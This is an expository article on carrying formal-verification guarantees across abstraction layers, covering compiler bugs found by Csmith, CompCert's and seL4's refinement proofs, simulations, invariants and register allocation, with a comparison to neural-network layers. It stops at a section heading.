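# Carrying guarantees across abstraction layers: from verified compilers and kernels to neural networks

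## Layers, specifications and guarantees

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a computer system will and will not do. Engineers have applied it to compilers, operating-system kernels and processors. A successful verification produces a theorem that covers every possible input, which testing can almost never do. But the theorem is about a description of the system, and a computer has several: a statement of what it should do, a program text, a list of machine instructions and a wiring plan for the chip. These are its abstraction layers. Each layer leaves out detail that the layer below fills in, and a fact proved about one layer holds at the next only if the two agree in the right way.

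### From a line of C to a circuit

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) opens with a tiny C function. It sets `x`, a signed one-byte number, to 1 and `y`, an unsigned one-byte number, to 255, then returns the result of `x > y`, which in C is 1 if the comparison is true and 0 if it is false.

The specification is the top layer of the stack. It is a formal statement of what a system may do, written in a language with an exact meaning. For this function, it can be a single equation, result = 0. The next layer down is the source code, which a programmer writes. Under the rules of C, the program widens both bytes to ordinary integers before it compares them, so the comparison is 1 > 255. That is false, so the result is 0 and the source code meets the specification.

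A compiler then translates the source into machine code, the instructions that the processor executes. In a straightforward translation for an x86 processor, the two numbers become the bit patterns 00000001 and 11111111. One instruction subtracts one number from the other and records facts about the result in a few one-bit flags, and another turns the flags into a 0 or a 1. The bit patterns don't record the types. The pattern 11111111 stands for 255 when read as an unsigned number and −1 when read as a signed one, and only the compiler's choice of instructions determines which reading the program uses.

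The next layer, the instruction set, describes how each instruction changes the processor's registers, flags and memory, but not how the hardware makes those changes. The bottom layer is the circuit, where the subtraction is a pattern of voltages in logic gates.

The version of GCC, a widely used free compiler, that shipped with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 compiled this function to return 1. (A compiler that loses track of `y`'s type would give this answer, since 1 is greater than −1.) A correct proof that the function returns 0 would hold for the source code but not for the compiled program. Inspecting the standard version of GCC would not have helped, because Ubuntu had patched its copy heavily and the base version did not have the bug.

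Yang and colleagues found such errors in every compiler they tested. Each one silently produced wrong code for some valid program, and several were in routine use for safety-critical embedded systems. The tests used Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs that each have only one correct result. They gave the same program to several compilers, and where the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs.

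Compiler bugs hardly matter for everyday software, since the programmers' own bugs far outnumber them. They matter most when programmers have taken the care to prove that their source code is correct. Testers run the compiled program, so good tests can catch the compiler's mistakes as well as the programmer's, as Leroy points out in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*. A proof about the source code can't catch mistakes that the compiler introduces.

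A guarantee can also fail even when the compiler is correct. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer. If a program does any of these things, the standard gives the whole program no meaning, and the compiler may do anything. Yang and colleagues mention a case from Google's Native Client, a system for running untrusted code safely. A routine rewrite had left the expression `1<<32` in the program, which is undefined on a machine with 32-bit integers, and the compiler turned a safety check into an instruction that does nothing, as the standard allowed. Anyone who read the source code and saw a working check was assuming a meaning that the standard doesn't give it.

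### What a guarantee consists of

Two systems have set the standard for proofs across layers. Xavier Leroy's group at the French institute Inria built CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, and proved that the assembly code it generates behaves as the source code prescribes, provided that the source code has no undefined behavior. The nuclear company Framatome uses CompCert to compile software for reactor protection, as Berard and Kreckel describe in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026).

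The other is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and keeps the other programs apart. Its developers have proved that its roughly 10,000 lines of C do only what its specification allows. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the kernel now runs in national security systems and in NIO's electric cars.

Both proofs need a semantics, an exact mathematical account of what a program, machine or network does when it runs. CompCert's *Context and motivations*, a page on the project's website, describes a semantics as a mathematical relation between programs and their possible behaviours. The project has one for C and one for the assembly language of each processor it supports. These are precise versions of the C standard and the manufacturers' manuals, which existed only in prose, and writing them meant settling questions that the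 prose leaves open. For example, Leroy's semantics for C fixes the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression, and it treats a read beyond the end of an array as "going wrong". Without such an account, the Native Client problem recurs in another form because, as Heiser notes, C is ambiguous enough that a compiler and a proof may each assume a different version of it.

Two layers are compared by their observable behaviour, meaning what the outside world can see of a run, because a circuit does a great deal that has no counterpart in a C program. For CompCert, observable behaviour is whether the program finishes, runs forever or stops on an error, together with every input and output operation it performs. Reads and writes of "volatile" variables also count, because such a variable may be connected to a motor or a sensor. Running time and memory use do not count, which matters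 for programs that handle secrets. The variables `x` and `y` are invisible under this definition, and the wrong result of the comparison becomes visible only when the program does something observable with it. Csmith's programs therefore end by printing a checksum of their global variables, so that most errors in the calculation show up in the output.

If each layer has a semantics and the layers share a notion of observable behaviour, agreement between them becomes a claim that can be proved. The usual claim is that the lower layer refines the higher one, meaning that the higher layer allows every observable behaviour of the lower.

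The proofs are far too long for people to check. The CompCert project estimates that its proofs would fill hundreds of pages on paper and that no mathematician would be willing to read them. The developers therefore use a proof assistant, a program that helps a person construct a proof and then checks every step. CompCert uses Coq, now called the Rocq Prover, and seL4 uses Isabelle/HOL. In Coq, the user states a theorem and then gives commands, called tactics, that search for a proof or build part of one. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted. Monniaux and Boulmé explain in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) that tactics must produce a complete proof object, which a comparatively small part of Coq, the kernel, checks from scratch.

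The kernel itself can have bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé cite a count of about one critical bug found in Coq per year. They do not think this is worrying for CompCert, because its developers would have to hit such a bug by accident, and it would have to let through a wrong optimisation that inspection and testing both failed to catch.

Everything that a guarantee depends on and that nobody has proved makes up its trusted computing base. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, traces the idea to John Rushby's work on computer security in 1981 and gives a division of it into three parts:

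- The formal models. If CompCert's semantics of a processor differs from the real processor, the theorem is about a machine that does not exist.
- Components without a formal model. CompCert's proof stops short of the assembler and the linker, which turn its output into a file that can run. In the case of seL4, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for ARM processors, along with the boot code and the hardware.
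- The tools that check the proof, such as Coq's kernel.

The seL4 developers advise worrying about the assumptions and much less about the proof checker. Heiser adds that one can prove that a kernel meets its specification and that the specification has particular properties, but not that the specification has all the properties people expect, because those expectations are informal. This is one reason the seL4 developers still test verified code, to check whether they wrote the specification they intended.

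### The layers of a neural network

For a neural network that finds pedestrians in images from a car's camera, the top layer is the intended task. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, write this task as an unknown function *f* that gives the right answer for every input. The developers have only a collection of images labeled with the right answers. There is no formula for *f*, and no formal definition of "pedestrian" from which to derive one.

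The second layer is the learned function, which Valot and colleagues write as *f̂*. It gives an output for every possible image, but the developers can compare it with *f* only on labelled images.

Underneath are the numbers that produce this function. The weights are the numbers that training sets and that afterwards stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers that the network computes on the way from one particular input to its output. A single unit of a network, a neuron, might take two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ and compute

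*a* = max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5).

Here 2, −1 and 0.5 are weights and *a* is an activation. For the inputs 3 and 1, the activation is 5.5. For the inputs 1 and 3, the sum is −0.5, so the activation is 0. A large network has billions of weights. The activations of one group of neurons are the inputs of the next.

These equations are about real numbers, but computers calculate in finite formats. The fourth layer is the numerical code, a program that carries out the multiplications and additions in a particular format and order. In an 8-bit integer format, whose largest value is 127, the sum 127 + 1 does not fit. In floating-point arithmetic, the order of additions can change the result. The network that developers trained and tested on large machines and the one that runs in a vehicle can therefore be two slightly different functions. The fifth layer is the chip. From the numerical code down,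 a neural network is ordinary software. It has the same layers of machine code, instruction set and circuit beneath it as any other program, and a compiler can introduce the same kinds of errors.

Neural networks differ from conventional software in where their higher layers come from. Training begins with more or less random weights. The training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times. People choose the examples, the measure of error and the architecture (the overall pattern in which the neurons connect), but they do not choose the weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

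The comparison with a compiler is an old one among people who study the insides of networks. Ordinary software goes from a design document to source code and from there to a binary, Chris Olah observes in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, whereas a network goes from a training objective straight to its weights, with nothing like source code in between. A 2022 note, Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, matches the parts in more detail: weights with the binary, architecture with the processor, activations with the contents of memory. Roughly, then, the two stacks line up like this:

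| | Conventional program | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What people want | Specification in a formal language | Intended task, known from examples and informal description |
| The method, in terms that people use | Source code | Nothing |
| The result for every input | What the semantics of the source code prescribes | Learned function |
| What the machine runs | Machine code | Weights, together with the numerical code |
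| Values during a run | Contents of memory and registers | Activations |
| Hardware | Instruction set and circuit | Instruction set and circuit |

Framatome's engineers draw a reactor-protection function as a diagram of blocks (adders, switches, delays) connected by lines that represent signals. A generator turns the diagram into C. A separate program, which shares no code with the generator, then checks that every block and line has an exact counterpart in the C code and that the calls come in an order the diagram permits. CompCert compiles the code only after this check. An engineer can therefore trace any adder in the diagram to its counterpart in the C code.

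Aviation rules expect engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that a neural network's weights limit such tracing because people cannot interpret them. A standard measure of test quality for conventional software, the share of code that the tests run, also fails for neural networks. Every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can score 100 per cent.

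A network may still contain something like a variable called "pedestrian". In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to cars, and the weights leading into them pick out windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. But finding that correspondence took a long investigation that might have turned out otherwise, and many neurons in the same network respond to several unrelated things. In CompCert and seL4, the people who built the layers could write down the state relation, which specifies which low-level states represent which high-level ones, but for a network somebody has to discover that relation, if one exists.

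Two questions remain. The first is how a guarantee passes from one layer to the next in the systems where this happens, and what must still be taken on trust. The second is how much of the method works for a neural network, where the lower layers are ordinary software but nobody wrote the link to human concepts.

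## Refinement: how a lower layer inherits a guarantee

Refinement is an inclusion between two sets of behaviours. Let *B*(*X*) be the set of all observable behaviours of a system *X*. A concrete system *C* refines an abstract description *A* when

*B*(*C*) ⊆ *B*(*A*).

The concrete system can have only behaviours that the description allows, though it need not have all of them. An allocator for four pages of memory is enough to show how to prove that a system meets this condition, and the proof can be checked by hand.

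### A page allocator

Operating systems divide memory into blocks of equal size called pages, and an allocator tracks which ones are free. In this example, a machine has four pages, numbered 0 to 3. A program can request a page, and the allocator returns a page number or "none". A program can also give a page back. These requests and responses are the observable behaviour. The data structure that tracks the free pages is internal.

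In the specification, the internal state is the set of free pages. When a program asks for a page, it may receive any page in the set, which is then removed. It may receive "none" only if the set is empty. When a program gives a page back, the page is added to the set.

The implementation stores the free pages in a four-bit word instead of a set. Bit *p*, counting from 0 at the right, is 1 if page *p* is free. To allocate a page, the code finds the lowest bit that is 1, clears it and returns its number. If the word is 0000, it returns "none". To free a page, it sets that page's bit to 1. If pages 1 and 2 are free, the set is {1, 2} and the word is 0110. Allocation takes page 1, leaving the set {2} and the word 0100. A programmer would probably clear the bit by computing *w* AND (*w* − 1), which here is 0110 AND 0101 = 0100. The specification contains no such subtraction and doesn't need to.

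Suppose pages 0 and 3 are initially in use and programs then ask for two pages. The specification allows two behaviours, answering 1 then 2 or answering 2 then 1. The implementation always answers 1 then 2, so the inclusion holds for these two requests. A refinement theorem must prove it for every possible sequence of requests.

Once it does, guarantees pass down without further work. Suppose the developers want to be sure that the allocator never hands out a page in use. This is easy to prove for the specification, because a page leaves the set when a program receives it and rejoins only when a program gives it back. Every behaviour of the implementation is also a behaviour of the specification, so the guarantee holds for the implementation too, without any reasoning about bits. *The formal verification of compilers* (Leroy, 2017) states the general rule. Let *G* be the set of behaviours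 that a guarantee permits. If *B*(*A*) ⊆ *G* and *B*(*C*) ⊆ *B*(*A*), then *B*(*C*) ⊆ *G*.

A guarantee that holds for the lower layer need not hold for the upper one. For example, "if pages 1 and 2 are free, page 1 is allocated first" is true of the word in the lower layer but not of the set in the upper layer. The rule also covers only guarantees that one can check on each behaviour separately. This excludes secrecy, because checking it requires comparing several runs.

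The seL4 specification deliberately lets the scheduler, which decides what runs next, pick any thread that is ready to run, as Heiser and his colleagues describe. The layer below fixes a priority-based policy. Anything proved about the specification therefore holds under that policy and would also hold under a different one.

If correctness is defined as inclusion, an allocator that never answers can count as correct, because it gives no wrong answers. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) separates safety requirements (nothing bad happens) from liveness requirements (something good eventually happens). Inclusion guarantees liveness only if never answering counts as a behaviour that the specification can forbid. CompCert handles this by including "runs forever" among the observable behaviours. seL4's proof had a similar problem with crashes. *Secure Microkernels,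 State Monads and Scalable Refinement* (Cock, Klein and Sewell) models an operation as a set of possible results. If a crash were simply an empty set, it would disappear when combined with the results of other paths. The paper therefore records failure in a separate flag and proves that the implementation can fail only where the specification fails.

### Matching steps instead of whole runs

There are infinitely many sequences of requests, so nobody can compare behaviours one at a time. A simulation proof compares single steps instead. It needs a state relation between the two layers. For the allocator, a set and a word are related if the set contains exactly the positions of the 1s in the word. Lynch and Vaandrager (1994), in *Forward and Backward Simulations Part I*, require two things of such a relation:

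- For every start state of the implementation, there is a related start state of the specification.
- Whenever a set *F* and a word *w* are related, and the implementation can step from *w* to *w*′, the specification can step from *F* to some *F*′ with the same request and answer, and *F*′ and *w*′ are again related.

The start states {1, 2} and 0110 are related. The implementation has three kinds of step to check:

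- A program asks for a page and the word contains a 1. The code takes the lowest such position, *i*. Since *F* and *w* are related, *i* is in *F*, so the specification may answer *i* as well. Removing *i* from the set and clearing bit *i* leaves a related pair.
- A program asks for a page and the word is 0000. The related set is empty, so "none" is the answer in both layers and nothing changes.
- A program gives back page *p*. One layer adds *p* to the set, the other sets bit *p*, and the results are related.

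That is the whole proof, and it covers runs of any length. Given any run of the implementation, we can build a matching run of the specification one step at a time. The start condition supplies the first set. Each implementation step then has a matching specification step that ends in a related set, from which we can match the next step.

| Event | Word afterwards | Set afterwards |
|---|---|---|
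| Start | 0110 | {1, 2} |
| Request, answer 1 | 0100 | {2} |
| Request, answer 2 | 0000 | { } |
| Page 3 comes back | 1000 | {3} |

The left-hand column is the same for both layers, so the specification allows this behaviour. The run was arbitrary, so the specification allows every behaviour of the implementation.

The proof must cover every step the implementation might take, but for each one it needs only one suitable specification step. When the code takes page 1, the proof uses the specification step that also takes page 1 and can ignore the one that takes page 2.

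This is manageable because the matching set depends only on the current word. Abadi and Lamport point out that, in general, the specification's internal state at some moment could depend on the entire run, and finding it might be hard. A state relation lets us reason about states and pairs of states instead of sequences.

An implementation step rarely corresponds to exactly one specification step. Real code needs several instructions to find a bit, clear it and return the answer, while the specification does all of this in one step. Lynch and Vaandrager's definition therefore lets several specification steps, or none, match one implementation step, as long as the observable events agree. Matching a step with no steps needs care. Leroy gives the example of a compiler that translates an endless, empty loop into no instructions. Each turn of the loop in the source program can be matched with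 zero steps of the compiled program, and the states stay related for ever. But the source program never finishes, while the compiled one continues past the loop. To prevent this, we can attach a whole number to each source state and require it to fall with every unmatched step. Since the number can't fall for ever, the compiled program must eventually take a step.

### Stacking proofs

Refinement is transitive because subset inclusion is: if *B*(*D*) ⊆ *B*(*C*) and *B*(*C*) ⊆ *B*(*A*), then *B*(*D*) ⊆ *B*(*A*). Suppose a hardware register stores the allocator's word inverted, with a 1 for each page in use, so that 0110 becomes 1001. The proof that the register version refines the word version needs only a relation between words and registers (flip every bit), and doesn't involve sets of free pages. This relation then combines with the one between words and the specification to link the register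 directly to the specification, with the free pages at the positions of the 0s.

Refinement proofs can be chained across a whole stack. Heiser and his colleagues prove that a detailed, executable model of seL4 refines the abstract specification, and separately that the C code refines the executable model. The theorem they want, that the C code refines the abstract specification, then follows in one line. Different people can work on different links, provided that adjacent proofs use exactly the same definition of the layer they share.

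### A cached count

On a machine with thousands of pages, a programmer might want to avoid searching the word when no page is free. The implementation can therefore also store a count of free pages, which starts at 2 for the word 0110. When a program asks for a page, the code answers "none" if the count is 0. Otherwise it takes the lowest 1 as before and subtracts 1 from the count. When a program returns a page, the code sets the page's bit to 1, and adds 1 to the count if the bit was 0 before.

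This program is correct, but the proof no longer works. The state relation compares the set with the word and ignores the count, so it relates the set {1, 2} to the word 0110 with any count, including 0. When the count is 0, the code returns "none", which the specification forbids while pages 1 and 2 are free. This state never occurs in a real run, but the step condition applies to all related states, and the proof does not yet rule this one out.

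The proof needs an invariant, a property that is true at the start and that every step keeps true. Here the invariant is that the count equals the number of 1s in the word. It holds at the start, when the word is 0110 and the count is 2. Allocation removes a 1 from the word and subtracts 1 from the count. Giving a page back either adds a 1 to the word and 1 to the count or changes neither. We then need to check the step condition only in states that satisfy the invariant. In those states, a count of 0 implies that the word is 0000 and the set is empty, so "none" is again a legitimate answer.

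The proof uses only the fact that the count is 0 exactly when the word is 0000. This is true throughout every real run, but it doesn't by itself guarantee that it still holds after the next step. For example, the word 0110 with a count of 1 satisfies it, but one allocation later the word is 0100 and the count is 0. So we have to prove the stronger property to get the weaker one. Cock and colleagues ran into this repeatedly with seL4. They hoped to manage with a simpler formulation, found after several thousand lines of proof that an operation broke it, and ended up with the complicated one. They advise starting with the strongest invariant that seems provable.

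Trying to prove an invariant also exposes bugs. Suppose the code adds 1 to the count whenever a program frees a page, without checking the bit. If a program frees page 1 when it is already free, the word stays at 0110 but the count rises to 3. After two allocations the word is 0000 and the count is 1, so on the next request the code will search the word for a 1 that isn't there. An attempt to prove the invariant fails at the line that adds 1 to the count. Violated invariants also revealed possible security attacks in seL4.

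Most of the work in a large proof goes into showing that every operation preserves the invariants. About 80 per cent of the properties that Heiser and his colleagues proved concern this. Their kernel has its own version of the cached count in its queues of runnable threads, which are sorted by priority and duplicate information already stored with each thread. Someone has to prove that the two copies agree. If other code can write to the memory that holds the count, one has to show that no other operation in the kernel disturbs it. For this reason, Cock and colleagues suspect that the effort for the whole verification grew with the square of the kernel's size, although the step-matching part grew only in proportion to it.

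An invariant may also fail briefly during an operation. Between clearing the bit and reducing the count, the allocator's two records don't match. This is harmless if nothing else can run in between, which is partly why seL4 keeps interrupts off most of the time while its code runs.

### Any relation that works will do

The state relation appears in the proof but not in the theorem, whose conclusion, *B*(*C*) ⊆ *B*(*A*), is only about requests and answers. Any relation that satisfies the start and step conditions therefore establishes the refinement, even if people disagree about whether it is natural or captures what the bits "really" mean.

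A wrong relation, on the other hand, can't produce a false theorem. Suppose someone reads the word from the wrong end, so that bit 0 stands for page 3, bit 1 for page 2 and so on. The start states still match, because 0110 is the same in both directions. But when the code hands out page 1, it leaves 0100, which represents {1} under this reading, while the specification has {2}. The step condition fails, and the mistake wastes perhaps an afternoon.

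This freedom ends at the boundary with the outside world. If the specification says that a register holds −3 and the implementation says that it holds a certain string of bits, then, as Abadi and Lamport note, one can't tell whether they agree without knowing how to read bits as an integer. That reading is part of what the theorem says, so people do have to agree on it. (The same is true of an alignment map, which translates a neural network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm, whenever the claim is about what the activations represent.)

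A refinement can also hold without any relation that proves it step by step. Suppose a specification shuffles the free pages at the start and hands them out in that order, while an implementation picks a random free page at each request. If pages 1 and 2 are free and there are two requests, both can return 1 then 2, or 2 then 1. But to match steps, the specification's order must be fixed before the implementation has picked a page. If that order is 1 then 2, the implementation may still return 2 first. Abadi and Lamport solve this by adding a prophecy variable to the implementation, which holds future choices and leaves the observable behaviour unchanged.

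The set of free pages doesn't have this problem, because the requests and answers so far always determine which pages it contains. For specifications of this kind, Lynch and Vaandrager prove that a suitable relation exists whenever the specification allows every finite behaviour of the implementation. The relation links each implementation state to the specification state that the same history leads to. It may not be convenient to reason about, though, and people still have to find one that is.

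### Two meanings of "forward simulation"

The proof above is a forward simulation in the sense used in seL4 and by Lynch and Vaandrager, because it matches every implementation step with a specification step. CompCert uses the same name for a proof in the opposite direction. In its *Module Smallstep*, a forward simulation matches every step of the source program, which is the higher layer, with steps of the compiled program.

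| Name | For every step of | there are matching steps of |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation in seL4 | the implementation (lower) | the specification (higher) |
| Forward simulation in CompCert | the source program (higher) | the compiled program (lower) |
| Backward simulation in CompCert | the compiled program (lower) | the source program (higher) |

Lynch and Vaandrager's "backward simulation" is different again. It matches implementation steps with specification steps but works from the end of a run towards its beginning. A contributor to *Forward vs. Backward Simulation in the Refinement Proof*, a discussion on the seL4 forum, calls the terminology "a bit of a mess".

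The difference matters because matching source steps with target steps proves *B*(*A*) ⊆ *B*(*C*), the reverse of the inclusion we need. A faulty allocator that can return 1, 2 or 3 from 0110 passes this test because it can match every step of the specification, even though page 3 is in use. The good allocator fails because the specification allows either 1 or 2, but code that takes the lowest bit never returns 2.

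The argument works if the lower layer is deterministic. Suppose the lower layer has exactly one behaviour, *c*, and the higher layer has at least one. If *B*(*A*) ⊆ {*c*}, then *B*(*A*) = {*c*} = *B*(*C*), so *B*(*C*) ⊆ *B*(*A*) also holds. For the allocator, one would first change the specification so that it always takes the lowest free page. The specification then returns 1 from {1, 2}, and a source-to-target proof shows that the code can return 1 from 0110. Since the code has only one behaviour from 0110, it always returns 1.

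Programs that read input can behave in more than one way, because the outside world may supply different values. CompCert therefore uses a slightly weaker condition, that two runs of the compiled program can differ only if the outside world responds differently. It also requires that if the source program can continue after one response, it can continue after any other possible response. CompCert's developers prove once and for all that, under these two conditions, a source-to-target simulation yields a target-to-source one for every source program that doesn't "go wrong".

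They take this detour because the direct proof is awkward for a compiler. Leroy illustrates this with the expression 1 + 2, which a simple compiler turns into three instructions: put 1 on a stack, put 2 on the stack, add. The source program does this in one step. After the first instruction, the machine is in a state that corresponds to no source expression, and a proof that starts from machine steps needs a definition of what that state stands for. A proof that starts from the source step can compare the states after all three instructions have run.

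The C standard allows some programs to have more than one behaviour. Suppose `f()` adds 1 to a variable that starts at 0 and returns the result, and `g()` subtracts 1 from the same variable and returns the result. Then `f() + g()` is 1 if `f()` is called first and −1 if `g()` is called first. The standard allows either order and the compiler picks one, so the compiled program has one behaviour where the source had two. This is a valid refinement, but source-to-target matching fails unless the source semantics fixes the order beforehand.

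### Five requirements

A refinement proof, in either direction, needs five things:

1. An exact semantics at each layer. Without one, *B*(*C*) isn't a definite set and the inclusion isn't a mathematical statement.
2. A formal specification at the top. Refinement carries guarantees down but doesn't create them. If the allocator's specification allowed any answer at all, every allocator would refine it, and the theorem would be worthless.
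3. A state relation. Someone has to find it, but nobody has to trust it, because the proof fails if it is wrong.
4. Invariants strong enough to exclude the states that would break the step condition and that never occur. The proof checks these too.
5. Steps that compose without accumulating error. Each matching step has to restore the state relation exactly, so that the millionth step starts from as good a position as the first. The same goes for layers. If each of ten translations changed the result in 1 per cent of cases, the bottom layer could disagree with the top in as many as 10 per cent.

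## CompCert: preserving a program's meaning through compilation

Unlike the page allocator, which had one specification and one implementation, a compiler needs a theorem that covers every program it might be given. CompCert's theorem is that for every source program *S* and assembly program *C*, if the compiler turns *S* into *C* without reporting an error, then *C* preserves the meaning of *S*. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejects every program also satisfies this theorem. Only ordinary testing can show whether CompCert accepts the programs people need, but the theorem rules out the more dangerous failure, in which the compiler silently produces wrong code.

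### What counts as the same meaning

The strongest way to make "preserves the meaning" exact is to require that both programs have the same behaviours:

*B*(*C*) = *B*(*S*).

Good compilers break this rule. The compiler may pick one of several permitted orders of evaluation, as with `f() + g()`, so *C* may have fewer behaviours than *S*. Optimisation can also remove an error. If a program computes `100 / n` and never uses the result, the source program goes wrong when `n` is 0. A compiler may still delete the unused division, which produces a program that runs normally.

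Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, therefore weakens the requirement to an inclusion with a condition:

If *S* cannot go wrong, then *C* cannot go wrong and *B*(*C*) ⊆ *B*(*S*).

This is refinement, restricted to source programs without undefined behaviour. It is awkward to prove directly for a compiler, so Leroy proves the easier statement that every behaviour of *S* other than going wrong is also a behaviour of *C*. This reversed inclusion is enough because the languages are deterministic, as with the source-to-target simulations described earlier.

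People who have verified a program usually want to know whether the compiled code still meets their specification. If *G* is the set of behaviours that the specification permits, they want *B*(*S*) ⊆ *G* to imply *B*(*C*) ⊆ *G*. For any single *G*, this is weaker than the conditional inclusion. In Leroy's example, the specification is "print a prime number". If the source program prints 7 and the compiled program prints 11, the compiled program still meets the specification, although the behaviour has changed. A compiler could use this freedom for extra optimisations, but its proof would then depend on each application's specification, and someone might have to redo it whenever that specification changed. A proof of the conditional inclusion covers every specification that excludes going wrong.

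### The condition on the source program

CompCert's semantics defines some behaviors that the C standard leaves undefined, so fewer programs count as going wrong. Signed integer overflow, for instance, has a definite result. Other errors still count as going wrong, such as using a null pointer or accessing memory beyond the end of an array. To define these errors precisely, the semantics treats memory as separate blocks and a pointer as a block plus a byte offset. A read at offset 40 in a 40-byte block goes wrong, even though a real machine would find some byte at that address.

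For a program that does this, the conditional inclusion guarantees nothing. CompCert's current theorem is a little stronger. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the compiled program must match the source program until the error and may then do anything. If a program writes a line to a log and then reads out of bounds, the compiled version still writes the line.

Anyone who relies on CompCert needs separate evidence that the source program is free of undefined behaviour, usually from a program proof or a static analyser. In *On Mechanized Semantics for Verified Compilation* (Kamburjan, 2024), Sandrine Blazy, one of CompCert's developers, says that users can also run their program in an interpreter derived from the C semantics. This catches undefined behaviour only in the runs they try.

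The theorem also doesn't cover a compiled program that runs out of stack space on a real machine, because requests for memory never fail in Leroy's 2009 semantics. No analysis of the C code can show that the program will have enough stack space.

### Many small translations

In Leroy's 2009 account, CompCert takes a program from Clight, a large subset of C, to PowerPC assembly in 14 passes and through 8 intermediate languages. Nine of the passes move the program to a new language:

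| Translation | What changes |
|---|---|
| Clight to C#minor | Operators and memory accesses no longer depend on the types of variables |
| C#minor to Cminor | Simple variables leave memory if the program never takes their address; the others get a place on the stack |
| Cminor to CminorSel | Operations that the processor offers replace general ones |
| CminorSel to RTL | The program becomes a graph of simple instructions with any number of temporary variables |
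| RTL to LTL | Processor registers and stack slots replace the temporary variables |
| LTL to LTLin | The graph becomes a list of instructions with labels and jumps |
| LTLin to Linear | Extra instructions move values between stack slots and registers |
| Linear to Mach | Each stack slot gets an exact position in memory |
| Mach to PowerPC | Each instruction becomes a fixed sequence of processor instructions |

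The other five passes improve the program within one language. For the comparison `x > y` that Ubuntu's GCC got wrong, the pass to C#minor must turn the types of the two bytes into explicit operations. The proof of that pass would fail if the compiler lost `y`'s type.

CompCert's many languages split the proof into parts that people can maintain, though Blazy says compiler writers find the number surprising. Constant propagation, for example, replaces a calculation with its result when the compiler can work it out in advance. This leaves the contents of memory and of every temporary variable the same at each point of the run. The state relation, which links the program's states before and after the pass, can therefore require identical values, and the only invariant it needs is that each variable's value matches the compiler's analysis. Register allocation moves values to new places but does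 not change memory or the order of instructions. A single proof from C to assembly would need one state relation covering types, stack positions, registers and jumps, and a change to any pass could affect all of it.

CompCert's proof requires an exact semantics for every language in the chain. Each intermediate language takes 300 to 600 lines of Coq, and Clight takes 1,100. Many of the languages differ only slightly, but Leroy found it more convenient to define each one separately than to define them as subsets of a few general languages. Putting the passes together is then easy. In CompCert's *Module Compiler*, which contains the current end-to-end theorem, the central argument is a list of 21 simulation proofs joined by transitivity.

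### Register allocation

RTL programs can use as many temporary variables as they like, but a processor has only a few dozen registers. The register allocator has to make variables share. Take this program:

1. *a* = input
2. *b* = *a* + 1
3. *c* = *a* × *b*
4. return *c*

Two registers are enough. The allocator can put *a* in R3 and *b* in R4, and then reuse R3 for *c*, because nothing reads *a* after line 3. With the input 4, the run looks like this:

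| After line | Source variables | Still to be read | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* = 4 | *a* | 4 | |
| 2 | *a* = 4, *b* = 5 | *a*, *b* | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | *a* = 4, *b* = 5, *c* = 20 | *c* | 20 | 5 |

The obvious state relation, in which every variable has the same value as its register, is too strong. It would require *R*(*v*) = *L*(φ(*v*)) for all *v*, where *R*(*v*) is the value of variable *v* in the source program, φ(*v*) is the register that the allocator assigns to *v*, and *L*(φ(*v*)) is the value in that register. After line 3, R3 would have to hold both 4 and 20. Two variables could share a register only when they happened to have equal values, so the proof would fail for every useful allocation.

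The relation that works requires *R*(*v*) = *L*(φ(*v*)) only for live variables, those whose current value the program may still read. After line 3, *a* is dead. The source program still stores 4 in *a*, but any other number would do, because nothing later depends on it. This property captures what register allocation has to preserve, yet Leroy remarks that he had never seen it stated explicitly in the compiler literature.

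The compiler finds the live variables by working backwards. If *A* is the set of variables live after an instruction, and the instruction stores a needed result in *r*, then the set before it is *A* without *r*, plus every variable the instruction reads. The set is {*c*} before line 4, {*a*, *b*} before line 3, and {*a*} before line 2. In a program with loops and branches, the compiler repeats the calculation until the sets stop growing. The proof only requires the sets to include every live variable. If the compiler wrongly counts a dead variable as live, it may waste a register, but the code will still be correct.

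The simulation proof matches each step of the RTL program, which is the higher layer, with one step of the LTL program. Consider line 3. Both *a* and *b* are live before it, so by the state relation R3 and R4 hold the same values as the source variables, and both programs compute the same product. The LTL program writes it to φ(*c*). This restores the relation for *c*, but it could damage the relation for some other live variable in the same register. The allocator therefore has to obey one rule: when an instruction writes to a variable, no other variable that is live afterwards may use the same register. If the allocator had put *b* in R3 as well, line 2 would have overwritten *a* while line 3 still needed it, and the proof would fail at that step. (Copies are an exception. After *d* = *a*, both variables hold the same value, so they may share a register, and the copy becomes an instruction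 that does nothing.)

This pass also removes the useless division from earlier. Its result is never live, so the compiler replaces the instruction with one that does nothing. If the division would have gone wrong, the source program has no step there, so the proof has no step to match.

### Proving a pass or checking its output

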